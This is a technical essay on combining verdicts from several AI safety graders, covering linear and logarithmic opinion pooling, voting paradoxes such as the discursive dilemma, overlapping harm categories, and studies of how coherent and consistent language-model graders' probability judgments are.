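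The order of updating and pooling still matters when evidence concerns a single leaf. Suppose new evidence is three times as likely under fraud as under violence or safe. In the example, updating first gives harm a probability of 0.647, and pooling first gives 0.667. An evaluator with a stable taxonomy might accept this small gap. The jump in the probability of fraud from 0.09 to 0.25 is a more serious reason for caution.

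### Reporting a set of distributions

Genest's theorem assumes that the combined answer is a single distribution. Stewart and Ojea Quintana drop this assumption. Their rule returns the set of all weighted averages of the graders' distributions. In the tree example, this gives harm a probability between 0.10 and 0.90, violence a probability between 0.01 and 0.81, and fraud a probability of exactly 0.09, because both graders give fraud 0.09.

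This rule passes both tests. For any given weights, the evaluator can add up categories before or after averaging, so she gets the same range for harm either way. Updating changes the weights in an average, but the set already contains the averages for all weights, so she ends up with the same set whether she pools or updates first. With the fraud evidence, the range for harm becomes 0.237 to 0.915 and fraud becomes 0.229 in either order.

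Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that the averages can be left out, because a set containing only the graders' original distributions also passes both tests. Unlike the set with averages, this set preserves any independence between events that all the graders agree on. Stewart and Ojea Quintana concede that a critic could call this declining to aggregate, but reply that a set can still represent a group's opinion and guide its decisions.

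The main drawback is that the range never narrows as the evaluator adds graders. Stewart and Ojea Quintana discuss Robert Nau's objection that a larger group should be able to give a more precise answer, and that a plain union of opinions gives no way to trust some people more than others. They reply that the purpose is to find common ground before an inquiry starts, and that larger groups naturally have less of it. Further evidence can then narrow the range, although it can also widen it for a time. For example, if the reviewer confirms that the output is harmful, the probability of fraud goes from exactly 0.09 to a range of 0.10 to 0.90.

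A wide range may also leave the decision open. Suppose that releasing a harmful output carries a loss of 4 and blocking a safe one a loss of 1. At a harm probability of 0.10, the expected loss is 0.40 for releasing and 0.90 for blocking, so the evaluator should release. At 0.90, the expected losses are 3.60 and 0.10, so she should block. Isaac Levi's decision rule permits any action that is best under some distribution in the set. Here it permits both, so she needs a second rule to choose between them. Under a rule from Gilboa and Schmeidler, she compares the worst expected losses, 3.60 for releasing and 0.90 for blocking, and therefore blocks. This rule always gives an answer, but in a choice like this one the answer depends only on the highest and lowest graders, so one erratic grader in a panel of nine could determine the decision.

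Ranges are most useful when graders apply different standards. If one grader treats all specific financial advice as unsafe and another doesn't, a range shows that the verdict depends on the policy, while an average would hide this. Ranges are less useful when the graders measure the same thing with different amounts of error. Stewart and Ojea Quintana distinguish between finding common ground and treating opinions as evidence. They say that someone who treats opinions as evidence should express her doubts about a member's competence through the likelihood of that member's reports.

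### Treating the reports as data

In that approach, the evaluator is a single Bayesian who starts with her own prior and learns what the graders reported. If $r_i$ is grader $i$'s report, then

$$P(c \mid r_1, \dots, r_n) \propto P(c) \times P(r_1, \dots, r_n \mid c).$$

The last factor is the probability of seeing this combination of reports when the true category is $c$. She doesn't average the graders' numbers. A grader that outputs 0.90 whenever the word "knife" appears may deserve very little attention, and she can learn this from labelled outputs.

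Suppose her base rates are 0.90 for safe and 0.05 each for violence and fraud. In her labelled data, the pattern "grader 1 is confident of violence, grader 2 is confident of safe" occurs for 2% of safe outputs, 12% of violent ones and 3% of fraudulent ones. Multiplying these by the base rates gives 0.018, 0.006 and 0.0015, so the probability of harm is 0.0075 / 0.0255 = 0.294. If she had recorded only the graders' harm totals, she would have seen the broader pattern "grader 1 is confident of harm, grader 2 is confident of safe". If that pattern occurs for 4% of safe outputs and 10% of harmful ones, the probability of harm is 0.010 / 0.046 = 0.217.

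So grouping first changes her answer, but she has no reason to mind. She learns less from the coarse reports, as Lindley argued, and each figure is correct given what she knows in that case. The figures are also compatible, because the broader pattern includes the narrower one along with others that have a lower risk of harm, and the average risk over all of them is 0.217.

Her case against external Bayesianity is subtler, because she reaches the same conclusion whether updating comes before or after pooling. If the graders have already updated on shared evidence and she knows how, she can recover their original reports (provided that no likelihood is zero), so she has the same information in either order. But she treats an updated 0.90 differently from an original 0.90, because the updated one partly reflects evidence she also has. External Bayesianity requires one fixed formula for both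 kinds of report, and she doesn't need one. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* likewise notes that a Bayesian with explicit likelihoods for the reports need not satisfy conditions that refer to arbitrary likelihoods.

A single pooling principle can also produce conflicting results by itself. *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* argues that one of the axioms proposed by Morris makes the results for discrete and continuous quantities conflict, and that the conflict disappears in a coherent approach.

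In practice, she would need too many probabilities. If nine graders each name one of the 58 categories at HarmProfile's finer level, there are 58⁹, or about 7 million billion, possible combinations of reports for every true category. No labelled data set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, and the problem is worse if graders report full probability distributions instead of single labels. She therefore has to assume a simpler model. The standard formulas are special cases of this approach, and each is only as good as the model it assumes. Assuming independent evidence gives multiplicative pooling. According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, a linear model with normally distributed errors gives a similar product with different exponents.

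Pennock and Wellman raise the further difficulty that a group has to decide whose prior to use. An evaluator working alone can use her own, but two laboratories that want to publish a joint figure may have to negotiate one.

### Fixing one partition

An evaluator who lacks the labelled data for a Bayesian model and has no use for ranges can keep the logarithmic pool if she applies it only to the finest partition she will ever need. Every grader reports on that partition, she pools the reports, and she adds the pooled probabilities to get any coarser figure. Her published figures are then consistent with each other, and updating on shared evidence gives the same result before or after pooling. In the tree example, she will always report a harm probability of 0.375.

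This is a convention, and the theorem still applies. Another evaluator with the same graders and a different partition will report a different number, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Results also stop being comparable when the taxonomy changes. Suppose a later version divides violence into threats and gore. Grader 1 splits its 0.81 for violence 90/10 between them, and grader 2 splits its 0.01 10/90. The pooled probability of harm falls from 0.375 to 0.324, although no grader's probability of harm or of violence has changed. To compare results across versions, the evaluator has to keep the graders' original numbers and pool them all again on one common partition.

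She could instead use only the coarsest partition, safe or harmful. The logarithmic pool then gives 0.50 and passes both tests, because there are only two categories. But she gets no figures for violence or fraud, and she can't properly use evidence that bears on only one of them.

With the linear pool, she can regroup categories freely but has to fix when she pools. She pools the graders' original distributions once and afterwards updates only the result, which has the same effect as updating the weights. She must decide in advance which facts the graders see and which she applies herself. If her team later moves account histories from her own evidence into the graders' prompts, the combined figures can change even if every grader updates perfectly.

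## From probabilities to verdicts: votes, thresholds and overlapping categories

An evaluator whose pooled probabilities are coherent can still publish verdicts that contradict each other. With equal weights, the linear pool in the running example gives 0.40 to safe, 0.30 to violence and 0.30 to fraud, so harm gets 0.60. If she reports the most probable of these three categories, her verdict is "safe". If she flags everything above 0.5, she flags harm but neither violence nor fraud, although they are the only two harms on her list.

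### Thresholds and the lottery paradox

Philosophers call this kind of contradiction the lottery paradox, after an example Kyburg gave in 1961. Someone knows that one of a million tickets will win. She gives each ticket a 0.999999 probability of losing, which seems high enough to believe that it will lose. She therefore believes that each ticket will lose and also that one will win.

The lottery problem also arises in a harm taxonomy, on a smaller scale. HarmProfile's finer level has 58 categories, including "safe", and each could have a probability of 1/58. The evaluator would then be 57/58, or about 98.3%, confident that any given category doesn't apply. To be sure of never ruling out all 58 at once, she has to be more than 98.3% confident before she rules out any one of them, and she will then often be unable to decide whether a category applies.

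She could try a different threshold at each level. If the threshold for harm is 0.5 and harm has 57 subcategories, a threshold of 0.5/57 ≈ 0.009 for each subcategory guarantees that at least one of them passes whenever harm does. However, an output with 0.02 for fraud and 0.98 for safe then gets a fraud flag but no harm flag.

No cleverer choice of thresholds gets around the problem. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, proved that, except in limiting cases, no rule for turning probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs meets four conditions:

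- The rule works for every coherent set of probabilities.
- The resulting beliefs are consistent and complete, so that for every proposition one accepts either it or its negation.
- Whether one accepts a proposition depends only on that proposition's own probability.
- Propositions with probability 1 or 0 keep those values as beliefs.

If someone drops completeness, leaving some questions open, but still accepts everything that follows from what she has accepted, the only rule left is to accept just what is certain. Dietrich and List think the least bad options are to let belief in a proposition depend on the probabilities of other propositions, or to drop the requirement to accept everything that follows.

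When a rule reports the most probable category, its verdict on one proposition depends on the probabilities of others. For example, whether it reports violence depends partly on how probable fraud is. The rule never contradicts itself within one partition, but it can do so across coarse and fine levels. Safe wins with 0.40 when violence and fraud are separate categories, but loses when they are combined into harm, which has 0.60.

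For some purposes the evaluator doesn't need beliefs. Suppose again that releasing a harmful output has a loss of 4 and blocking a safe one has a loss of 1. She should block whenever the probability of harm is above 0.20, so she blocks this output. Sending it to a fraud specialist is a separate decision with its own losses, and she can consistently block the output without calling the specialist. The problem arises when she publishes her verdicts as statements about what the output contains.

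### Votes, and the discursive dilemma

Many graders return only a label, and the evaluator counts votes. Suppose five graders each choose one of four exclusive categories:

| | Safe | Violence | Fraud | Hate | Unsafe (any harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders 1 and 2 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Grader 3 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Grader 4 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grader 5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
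| Votes in favour | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output is safe under plurality voting, where the category with the most votes wins, but unsafe by three to two under a majority vote between safe and unsafe. Separate majority votes on the three harms reject each one by four to one.

The vote shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 are coherent. They match what the linear pool returns if every grader gives probability 1 to its own label. Dietrich and List's work on beliefs relies on this parallel, in which voters correspond to possible states of the world and vote shares to probabilities. For both votes and probabilities, the contradiction arises only when someone turns coherent fractions into yes-or-no verdicts.

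That step also brings back a problem that the linear pool had avoided. Suppose graders 3, 4 and 5 had all chosen violence, and violence had won by three votes to two. If a later taxonomy splits violence into threats, gore and incitement, and each of the three graders chooses a different one, safe wins with two votes against one for each of the others. Under plurality voting, as under the logarithmic pool, splitting harm while leaving safe whole can only help safe.

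Votes scatter more as the taxonomy gets finer. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) estimates that two voters choosing evenly among many options agree with a probability of about one divided by the number of options, plus a little for the evidence they share. With 58 categories, that is below 2%. Real graders don't choose at random, so they will agree far more often, but the paper found the same tendency in medical diagnosis, where majority voting over more than 100 possible diseases beat the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

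Legal scholars found the conflict between the two majorities before automated graders existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* retells a court case from Kornhauser and Sager. A defendant is liable if the contract forbade an action and she did it. One of three judges accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, but so does the verdict that she isn't liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions.

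In the court case the conclusion needs every condition, whereas an output is unsafe if even one harm applies. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives an example of the second structure. All the members of a legislature want to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons, such as its beauty, its biodiversity or its religious significance. When they try to agree on a statement of why it deserves protection, a majority rejects each proposed wording. Similarly, five graders that each named a different harm would agree unanimously that the output was unsafe, but would reject each harm by four votes to one.

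### Why the same conditions give averaging for probabilities and dictatorship for verdicts

Like majority voting, every other reasonable voting rule of the same type fails. In the first part of their work on general pooling, Dietrich and List compare what two conditions imply for probabilities and for verdicts. The conditions are eventwise independence (the combined answer on each category depends only on the graders' answers on that category) and respect for unanimity. They lead to the linear pool for probabilities over three or more exclusive categories, much as in McConway's theorem, but for yes-or-no verdicts that must be consistent and complete, they lead to a rule that copies one grader.

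Dietrich and List explain the difference by treating verdicts as probabilities that can only be 0 or 1. The conditions require a weighted average for both probabilities and verdicts. But if a grader with weight 0.2 votes yes and all the others vote no, the average is 0.2, which is not a verdict. An average of zeros and ones is always 0 or 1 only if one grader has all the weight.

The same thing can be shown with votes alone. Suppose some group of graders is strong enough to make violence win when everyone else votes for safe. Now let part of the group switch to fraud. Safe has the same votes as before, so it still loses, and either violence or fraud has to win. One part of the group is therefore strong enough to win by itself. The evaluator can divide that part in the same way, and go on until a single grader remains whose choice wins whatever the others do. (The argument from McConway's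 theorem that all categories share one function works here too, so this grader decides every category.)

Majority rule can give inconsistent verdicts when a broad category is divided into narrower ones. If three of five graders flag violence but each chooses a different type, violence gets a majority but none of its types does. The linear pool avoids this because a weight of 0.6 on violence can be divided into 0.2 on each of the three types.

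An evaluator can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. She might allow incomplete verdicts, such as "unsafe, kind undecided", which seems to describe the five votes accurately. A stricter version requires more than three quarters of the votes for every yes and every no. With four categories, she can then never rule out all of them. In the example, she rules out violence, fraud and hate by four to one and has no verdict on safe. She doesn't contradict herself, but she has to avoid inferring from these verdicts that the output is safe, which three of her five graders deny.

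Graders can also avoid contradictions by voting on the categories in a fixed order and letting earlier results bind later ones, which the encyclopedia calls a sequential priority rule. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on the order. If the five graders vote on violence, fraud and hate first, all three fail and the output is safe by elimination. If they vote on safe, violence and fraud first, all three fail and the output is hate by elimination, although four of the five graders voted against hate.

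### Deciding the categories first, or the overall verdict first

The usual way out of the dilemma is to choose which questions the group votes on, and to derive or omit the rest. In the procedure List calls premise-based, the group votes on each reason and derives the conclusion. A safety panel would vote on each harm and call the output unsafe if the graders vote that any harm is present. In the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the conclusion. The output the five graders judged is safe if the evaluator has them vote on the categories, and unsafe if she has them vote on the overall verdict.

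An evaluator who switches from voting on the overall verdict to voting on each harm category, and keeps the same voting rule, may flag fewer outputs but never more. Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, shows that when any one reason is enough for a yes, voting on the reasons gives a no whenever voting on the conclusion does. If most graders call an output safe, each of them has rejected every harm, so no harm can have a majority.

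List connects the choice to a debate about democracy. What he calls the minimal liberal account holds that people who disagree deeply can still agree on what to do, and that forcing them to agree on reasons may break up that agreement. For example, citizens can support human rights while disagreeing about where those rights come from. Similarly, graders from different developers may draw the line between harassment and hate in different places but agree that a message should not go out. The comprehensive deliberative account holds that a decision is legitimate only if the group can state its reasons, and if its reasons and decisions are coherent as a whole. A developer whose model failed a safety test has some reason to favor this account, since a verdict of "unsafe, but not under any of our policies" doesn't tell her what to fix.

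The two procedures can also differ in how often they are right. By the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that voters err independently and each is right more than half the time. Miyashita finds that under similar assumptions, voting on the reasons always approaches the truth, but voting on the conclusion does so only under a further condition.

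That condition can easily fail when the list of harms is long. Suppose each grader checks an output for 14 harms separately and is right 95% of the time on each, with independent errors. If the output is harmless, the probability that a grader clears it on all 14 is only 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49. A panel of nine that votes on the overall verdict will then clear it about 47% of the time, and a larger panel will do worse. If the nine graders instead vote on each harm, they will clear the output more than 99.9% of the time, because five of them will rarely raise the same false alarm.

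The advantage reverses when graders detect harm reliably but disagree on its label. Suppose an output is harmful, and each of five graders independently detects this 90% of the time but then picks at random among three plausible labels. A majority vote on the overall verdict catches the harm 99% of the time. A majority vote on each label catches it only 49% of the time, because at least three graders have to pick the same label.

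Some evidence on scattered votes comes from *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), in which panels of language models looked for faulty steps in long chains of mathematical reasoning. When a step counted as faulty only if a majority of the panel had marked that exact step, 86% to 93% of the steps counted were really faulty, but the panels found only 38% to 63% of the faults. Counting every step that any model had marked kept most of the benefit of using several models, because the models were more inclined to miss faults than to invent them. Claude Opus 4.6 alone had a precision of 82% and found 63% of the faulty steps. A narrow harm category is a little like a single step in a long argument, so majority votes on narrow categories will probably miss a good deal too, though the percentages may not carry over.

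The calculations also overstate the benefit of every kind of voting because they assume independent errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge panels drawn from its five best small judges. The best panel reached an accuracy of 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best judge alone, because the judges shared most of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found the same weakness in a larger panel. If graders tend to raise the same false alarms, deciding the categories first protects a harmless output much less than the calculated 99.9% implies.

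An evaluator whose graders often miss harms, or confuse one with another, has good reason to take the overall vote first and report the category separately, allowing "undecided" as an answer. If her graders work through a long checklist and tend to find something on it, she should take a vote on each item instead. She could probably find out which kind of grader she has by testing them on a few hundred labelled outputs.

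### When several harms can apply at once

So far every output has had exactly one category, but real outputs can fit several. A message that demands money with a threat may well be both violence and fraud. If the evaluator stops filing each output under its main harm, every harm becomes a separate yes-or-no question, and each grader's probabilities for the harms no longer have to sum to a fixed total.

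When harm categories can overlap, any combination of yes and no is possible, so majority votes on the separate harms can't contradict one another. They can still contradict a majority vote on whether the output is unsafe overall. Accepting any harm that at least one grader reports avoids this contradiction too, because the output then has an accepted harm exactly when at least one grader considers it unsafe. But this rule increases false alarms. Nine graders checking 14 harms each make 126 judgments, and if each judgment has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, only 0.2% of harmless outputs would pass. At an error rate of 0.1%, 88% would.

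With probabilities, the evaluator needs a way to get from the separate harms to "any harm". If $p_j$ is the probability of harm $j$, coherence alone gives her only a range:

$$\max_j p_j \;\le\; P(\text{any harm}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_j p_j\Big).$$

"Any harm" can't be less probable than the most probable single harm. It equals that figure if the other harms occur only in outputs that also have the most probable one. It can't exceed the sum either, and it equals the sum (if that is at most 1) when no two harms ever occur together. If the harms are independent of one another, she can multiply the probabilities that each is absent:

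$$P(\text{any harm}) = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_j).$$

If each of fourteen harms has a probability of 0.05, the probability of at least one is between 0.05 and 0.70, and if the harms are independent it is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the evaluator could defend either verdict. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe if any of ShieldGemma's four probabilities exceeded 0.5, which in effect uses the bottom of the range. Under this rule, a response with four probabilities of 0.4 would count as safe, although the probability of any harm would be 0.87 if the four were independent.

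Harms probably tend to occur together, since a model that complies with one bad request is likely to break several policies in the same answer. The true probability of "any harm" is then lower than the independence formula gives, but the separate probabilities don't determine how much lower. The grader would have to give its probability for "any harm" directly, or for combinations of harms.

### Averaging does not preserve independence

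When harms overlap, even an evaluator who uses the linear pool can get two answers for the probability of any harm. Suppose grader 1 gives violence and fraud probabilities of 0.5 each, grader 2 gives them 0.1 each, and both treat the two harms as independent. Grader 1's probability of any harm is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and grader 2's is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. These average to 0.47. If the evaluator first averages the graders' probabilities for each harm, she gets 0.3 for both, and the independence formula then gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

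The linear pool hasn't lost its marginalization consistency. That property concerns exclusive categories, and here the exclusive categories are the four combinations of the two harms:

| | Neither | Violence only | Fraud only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grader 2 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Linear pool | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Pooling the combinations gives 0.30 for violence, 0.30 for fraud and 0.47 for any harm, the last of which matches the average of the graders' own figures. Averaging has made violence and fraud dependent, as in Kyburg and Pittarelli's coin example, which has the same numbers, so the probability of both is 0.13 instead of 0.09. The evaluator who got 0.51 had assumed that the two were still independent after averaging.

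For two harms, with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ from grader $i$, the gap between her two answers is

$$\sum_i w_i\, p_i q_i - \Big(\sum_i w_i\, p_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w_i\, q_i\Big),$$

which is the covariance of the graders' probabilities. It is positive when a grader that is strict about violence is also strict about fraud, as here. If grader 1 instead gave 0.5 and 0.1, and grader 2 gave 0.1 and 0.5, it would be −0.04, and averaging the harms first would give the lower answer. With more harms the gap can grow. If one grader gives 0.10 to each of 14 harms and another gives them all 0, the graders' own figures for any harm average to 0.39. Averaging each harm first gives 0.05 and therefore 0.51 overall.

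Statisticians have known since at least 1903 that averaging can hide an independence on which everyone agrees, as Pennock and Wellman note. The logarithmic pool does better on this point. It keeps two events independent if all the agents consider them so, provided that it pools the four combinations. But it doesn't have marginalization consistency, so the inconsistency turns up elsewhere. For the two graders at 0.5/0.5 and 0.1/0.1, the probability of any harm is:

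| | Pool each harm, then apply the independence formula | Pool the four combinations | Pool the graders' own figures for "any harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.510 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.456 |

With a third event, the logarithmic pool can also fail to preserve independence that the agents agree on. Suppose the agents agree that violence and fraud are independent, but think that both make a user complaint more likely. Pooling over all combinations of the three events will then generally make violence and fraud dependent. Pennock and Wellman consider rules that preserve full agreement and compute the pooled probability of each combination, apart from rescaling, only from the agents' probabilities for that combination. They prove that any such rule that always preserves agreed independence must copy one agent.

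The right figure, 0.47 or 0.51, depends on what the evaluator's weights mean. If she thinks one of the graders is right but doesn't know which, 0.47 is correct, because the dependence between the harms is real. Grader 1 thought violence five times as likely as grader 2 did, so learning that the output is violent would raise grader 1's weight from 1/2 to 5/6 and the probability of fraud from 0.30 to 0.43. If she instead treats each grader's figure for each harm as a noisy estimate of that harm's underlying probability, and has her own reasons for considering the harms independent, she should combine the graders' figures for each harm first and use 0.51.

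Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, defend the second approach as premise-based pooling. The group pools the probabilities of basic events, then works out the probabilities of compound events using an estimate of how the basic events are correlated, which can itself come from pooling the members' opinions. They argue that people usually judge "rain or heat" by thinking about rain, heat and the connection between them, so an opinion about the compound adds nothing to the opinions behind it. They accept that the group may override agreement about a compound event, because the agreement may be spurious. For example, the graders at 0.5/0.1 and 0.1/0.5 both put "any harm" at 0.55, one mainly because of violence and the other because of fraud, but premise-based pooling with independent harms gives 0.51.

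## When a single grader contradicts itself across levels

In every example so far with exclusive categories, a grader's probabilities for violence and fraud added up to its probability of harm. They always do if the grader returns one distribution over the whole list, because the evaluator adds them to get the probability of harm. But she may write a separate prompt for each category and another for whether the output is harmful at all. The grader answers each prompt without access to its other answers, so it may give 0.80 for harm, 0.70 for violence and 0.25 for fraud, even though the last two add up to 0.95.

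### Is the grader or the pooling rule at fault?

Such a mismatch is not always a contradiction. The probabilities of violence and fraud may add up to more than the probability of any harm if an output can be both violent and fraudulent, or to less if the list leaves out some harms. The evaluator can call a grader incoherent only if she states in her prompts that exactly one of safe, violence and fraud applies.

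Suppose they do. Write $h_i$ for grader $i$'s answer to the harm prompt and $f_i$ for the sum of its separate answers on the kinds of harm. Under the linear pool, adding up the pooled fine scores and pooling the coarse ones give results that differ by

$$\sum_i w_i\,(f_i - h_i).$$

The linear pool doesn't create this gap, so any gap after pooling comes from the graders. But the pooled gap can be zero even when individual graders have gaps, because one grader's excess of 0.10 can cancel another's shortfall of 0.10. She therefore has to compare $f_i$ with $h_i$ for each grader before pooling.

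The logarithmic pool depends on the partition even when every grader is coherent, so here two causes mix. If she takes $1 - h_i$ as the probability of safe on both routes, then

$$\frac{\text{fine-level odds of harm}}{\text{coarse-level odds of harm}} = A_H \times \prod_i \left(\frac{f_i}{h_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

The affinity $A_H$ is the part of the ratio that comes from the pooling rule, and the product is the part that comes from the graders. In the running example, the affinity is 0.553. If both graders' fine scores were 20% too high relative to their coarse scores, the ratio would be 0.663, and the fine-level probability of harm would be 0.499 instead of 0.453. If they were 81% too high, the two routes would agree by accident.

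A gap can also be noise rather than a real conflict between the model's judgments. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separated the two by asking some questions in three wordings. If a model's gap scatters around zero as the wording changes, its answers are unstable, and averaging several of them will help. If the gap stays on one side of zero, the conflict is real, and asking again won't remove it. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, which is about 6 percentage points near a probability of one half. After Potash subtracted the noise, GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, which is within the margin of error of zero, and Gemini's was 0.28.

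### Unpacking and partition dependence in people

People contradict themselves in this way too, usually in a predictable direction. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people's probability judgments depend partly on how an event is described. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) summarizes the theory's predictions. The probabilities people give to an event and its opposite sum to about 1, but those they give to three or more possibilities that cover every case sum to more than 1. People also consider an event more probable when its description lists its parts, an effect known as unpacking. A reviewer who gives "harm" a probability of 0.60 might give "violence, fraud or some other harm" 0.70, perhaps because the longer description reminds her of more ways an output can be harmful.

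Partition dependence is a related effect, in which people's probabilities lean towards an even split over the categories a question lists. Suppose a reviewer's considered probability of harm is 0.10, but her answers give that judgment a weight of 0.8 and an even split a weight of 0.2. Asked to divide her probability between safe and harmful, she gives harm 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Asked to divide it among safe and HarmProfile's 57 harms, she gives the harms a total of about 0.28. Her probabilities add up to 1 both times, so a check on either list alone would miss the problem.

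### Do language models do the same?

Early results suggested that a single grader might contradict itself. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events. Its answers systematically violated the rules of probability, in ways that resembled people's errors.

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. For 100 of them, the labels were that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other 60 concerned what a medical abstract supports. Every prompt said that exactly one label applies. Separate prompts asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, whether it was "either" Y or Z, and which label applied. The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers such questions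 with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model whose probabilities they read from its first output token.

| Average over 160 texts | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three labels, asked one at a time | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| "Either Y or Z", minus the sum of Y and Z | 0 | −0.137 | −0.041 |
| "Either Y or Z", minus "not X" | 0 | −0.050 | −0.063 |

Jev's three answers summed to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 texts, as support theory predicts for people, while Qwen's summed to less than 1 on 132. Neither model showed the unpacking effect, in which naming Y and Z raises the probability above that of "not X". Naming them lowered it instead. The second row matters most for an evaluator because it compares a group with its parts. In both models, the probabilities of the parts, when asked for separately, add up to more than the probability of the group.

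The same model can look strongly incoherent or nearly coherent on this test, depending on how the evaluator reads its probabilities. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen to write its probabilities out, its average for a single label was 0.342, so the three labels' probabilities summed to about 1.03 instead of 0.71.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on stock returns. Each prompt gave 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range or combination of ranges. They scored each set of answers by its distance from the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest change to any one answer. The average distance ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In one of their examples, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the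 combined range 0.8167, which is more than their sum of 0.7833 and so the opposite of Jev's error.

Potash's seven models did not all deviate in the same direction either. He asked each model for a probability directly and for the probabilities needed to calculate it, such as the probability of each possible fault in a machine and of a symptom given each fault. Direct answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to be higher than the calculated ones, and Gemini's tended to be lower. For the most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven were nearly coherent on simple calculations for which the prompt stated every probability. The gaps grew on problems that combined several claims. Haiku's and Gemini's were especially large when such problems also used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, while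 DeepSeek's persisted even when the prompt gave every number.

Some tests cover only pairs of opposites. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with people, and Li and colleagues report that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite matched almost perfectly. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that the numbers models assign to opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", have sums closer to 100% than people's do. Support theory predicts that even people do fairly well on opposites, so we can infer little from these results about a list of 15 or 57 harms.

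None of these experiments used harm categories. No published study appears to have tested the question directly by asking a grader about a broad harm and, separately, about each of its parts. The existing results give an evaluator good reason to expect incoherent answers from separate prompts, but they don't let her predict the direction of the incoherence in a grader she hasn't checked.

Asking all the questions in one prompt may prevent the problem. When GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities for all 14 of Andrews and Sarkar's events in a single answer, its incoherence fell to roughly what rounding would produce. But sending Jev ten questions in one request made no difference. Jev's answers to "which label applies?" are coherent, but they differ from its yes-or-no answers by 0.09 on average. Using a single list also allows partition dependence, because a different list might give a different total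 for harm.

### How steady graders are on different harms

In the closest evidence on harm itself, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a different kind of consistency, namely how often a grader agrees with itself when the language or style of a response changes, and how often graders agree with one another. They started from AIR-Bench prompts in two risk groups. The first, which they call operational misuse, covers advice in regulated industries and automated decisions, such as predicting a credit score. The second covers violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. They changed names, places and other details to get 300 prompts in the first group and 56 in the second. GPT-4o-Mini wrote all the responses, and Google Translate turned the English texts into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

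The six graders were Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-4o-Mini (OpenAI), Llama 3.3 70B (Meta), Command-A (Cohere), and Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both Google). Each grader answered yes or no on six criteria. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The first two columns of figures show its range over graders, and the last two show its range over languages.

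| Criterion | Same grader across languages, advice | Same grader across languages, violence | Between graders, advice | Between graders, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.09 to 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.80 | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 0.20 to 0.77 | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.00 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Warnings | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.88 | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
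| Explanation | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.20 to 0.99 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.09 to 0.75 | 0.02 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

(The paper's French and Farsi figures for agreement between graders on advice are identical throughout, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Graders agree well on whether a response to a violent prompt is a refusal, which they can see from the wording, but they agree no better than chance on whether advice is safe. Some of the low alpha values exaggerate the disagreement, because alpha falls when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Command-A's safety verdicts on advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.09. GPT-4o-Mini gave the same verdict on advice every time, which leaves its alpha undefined.

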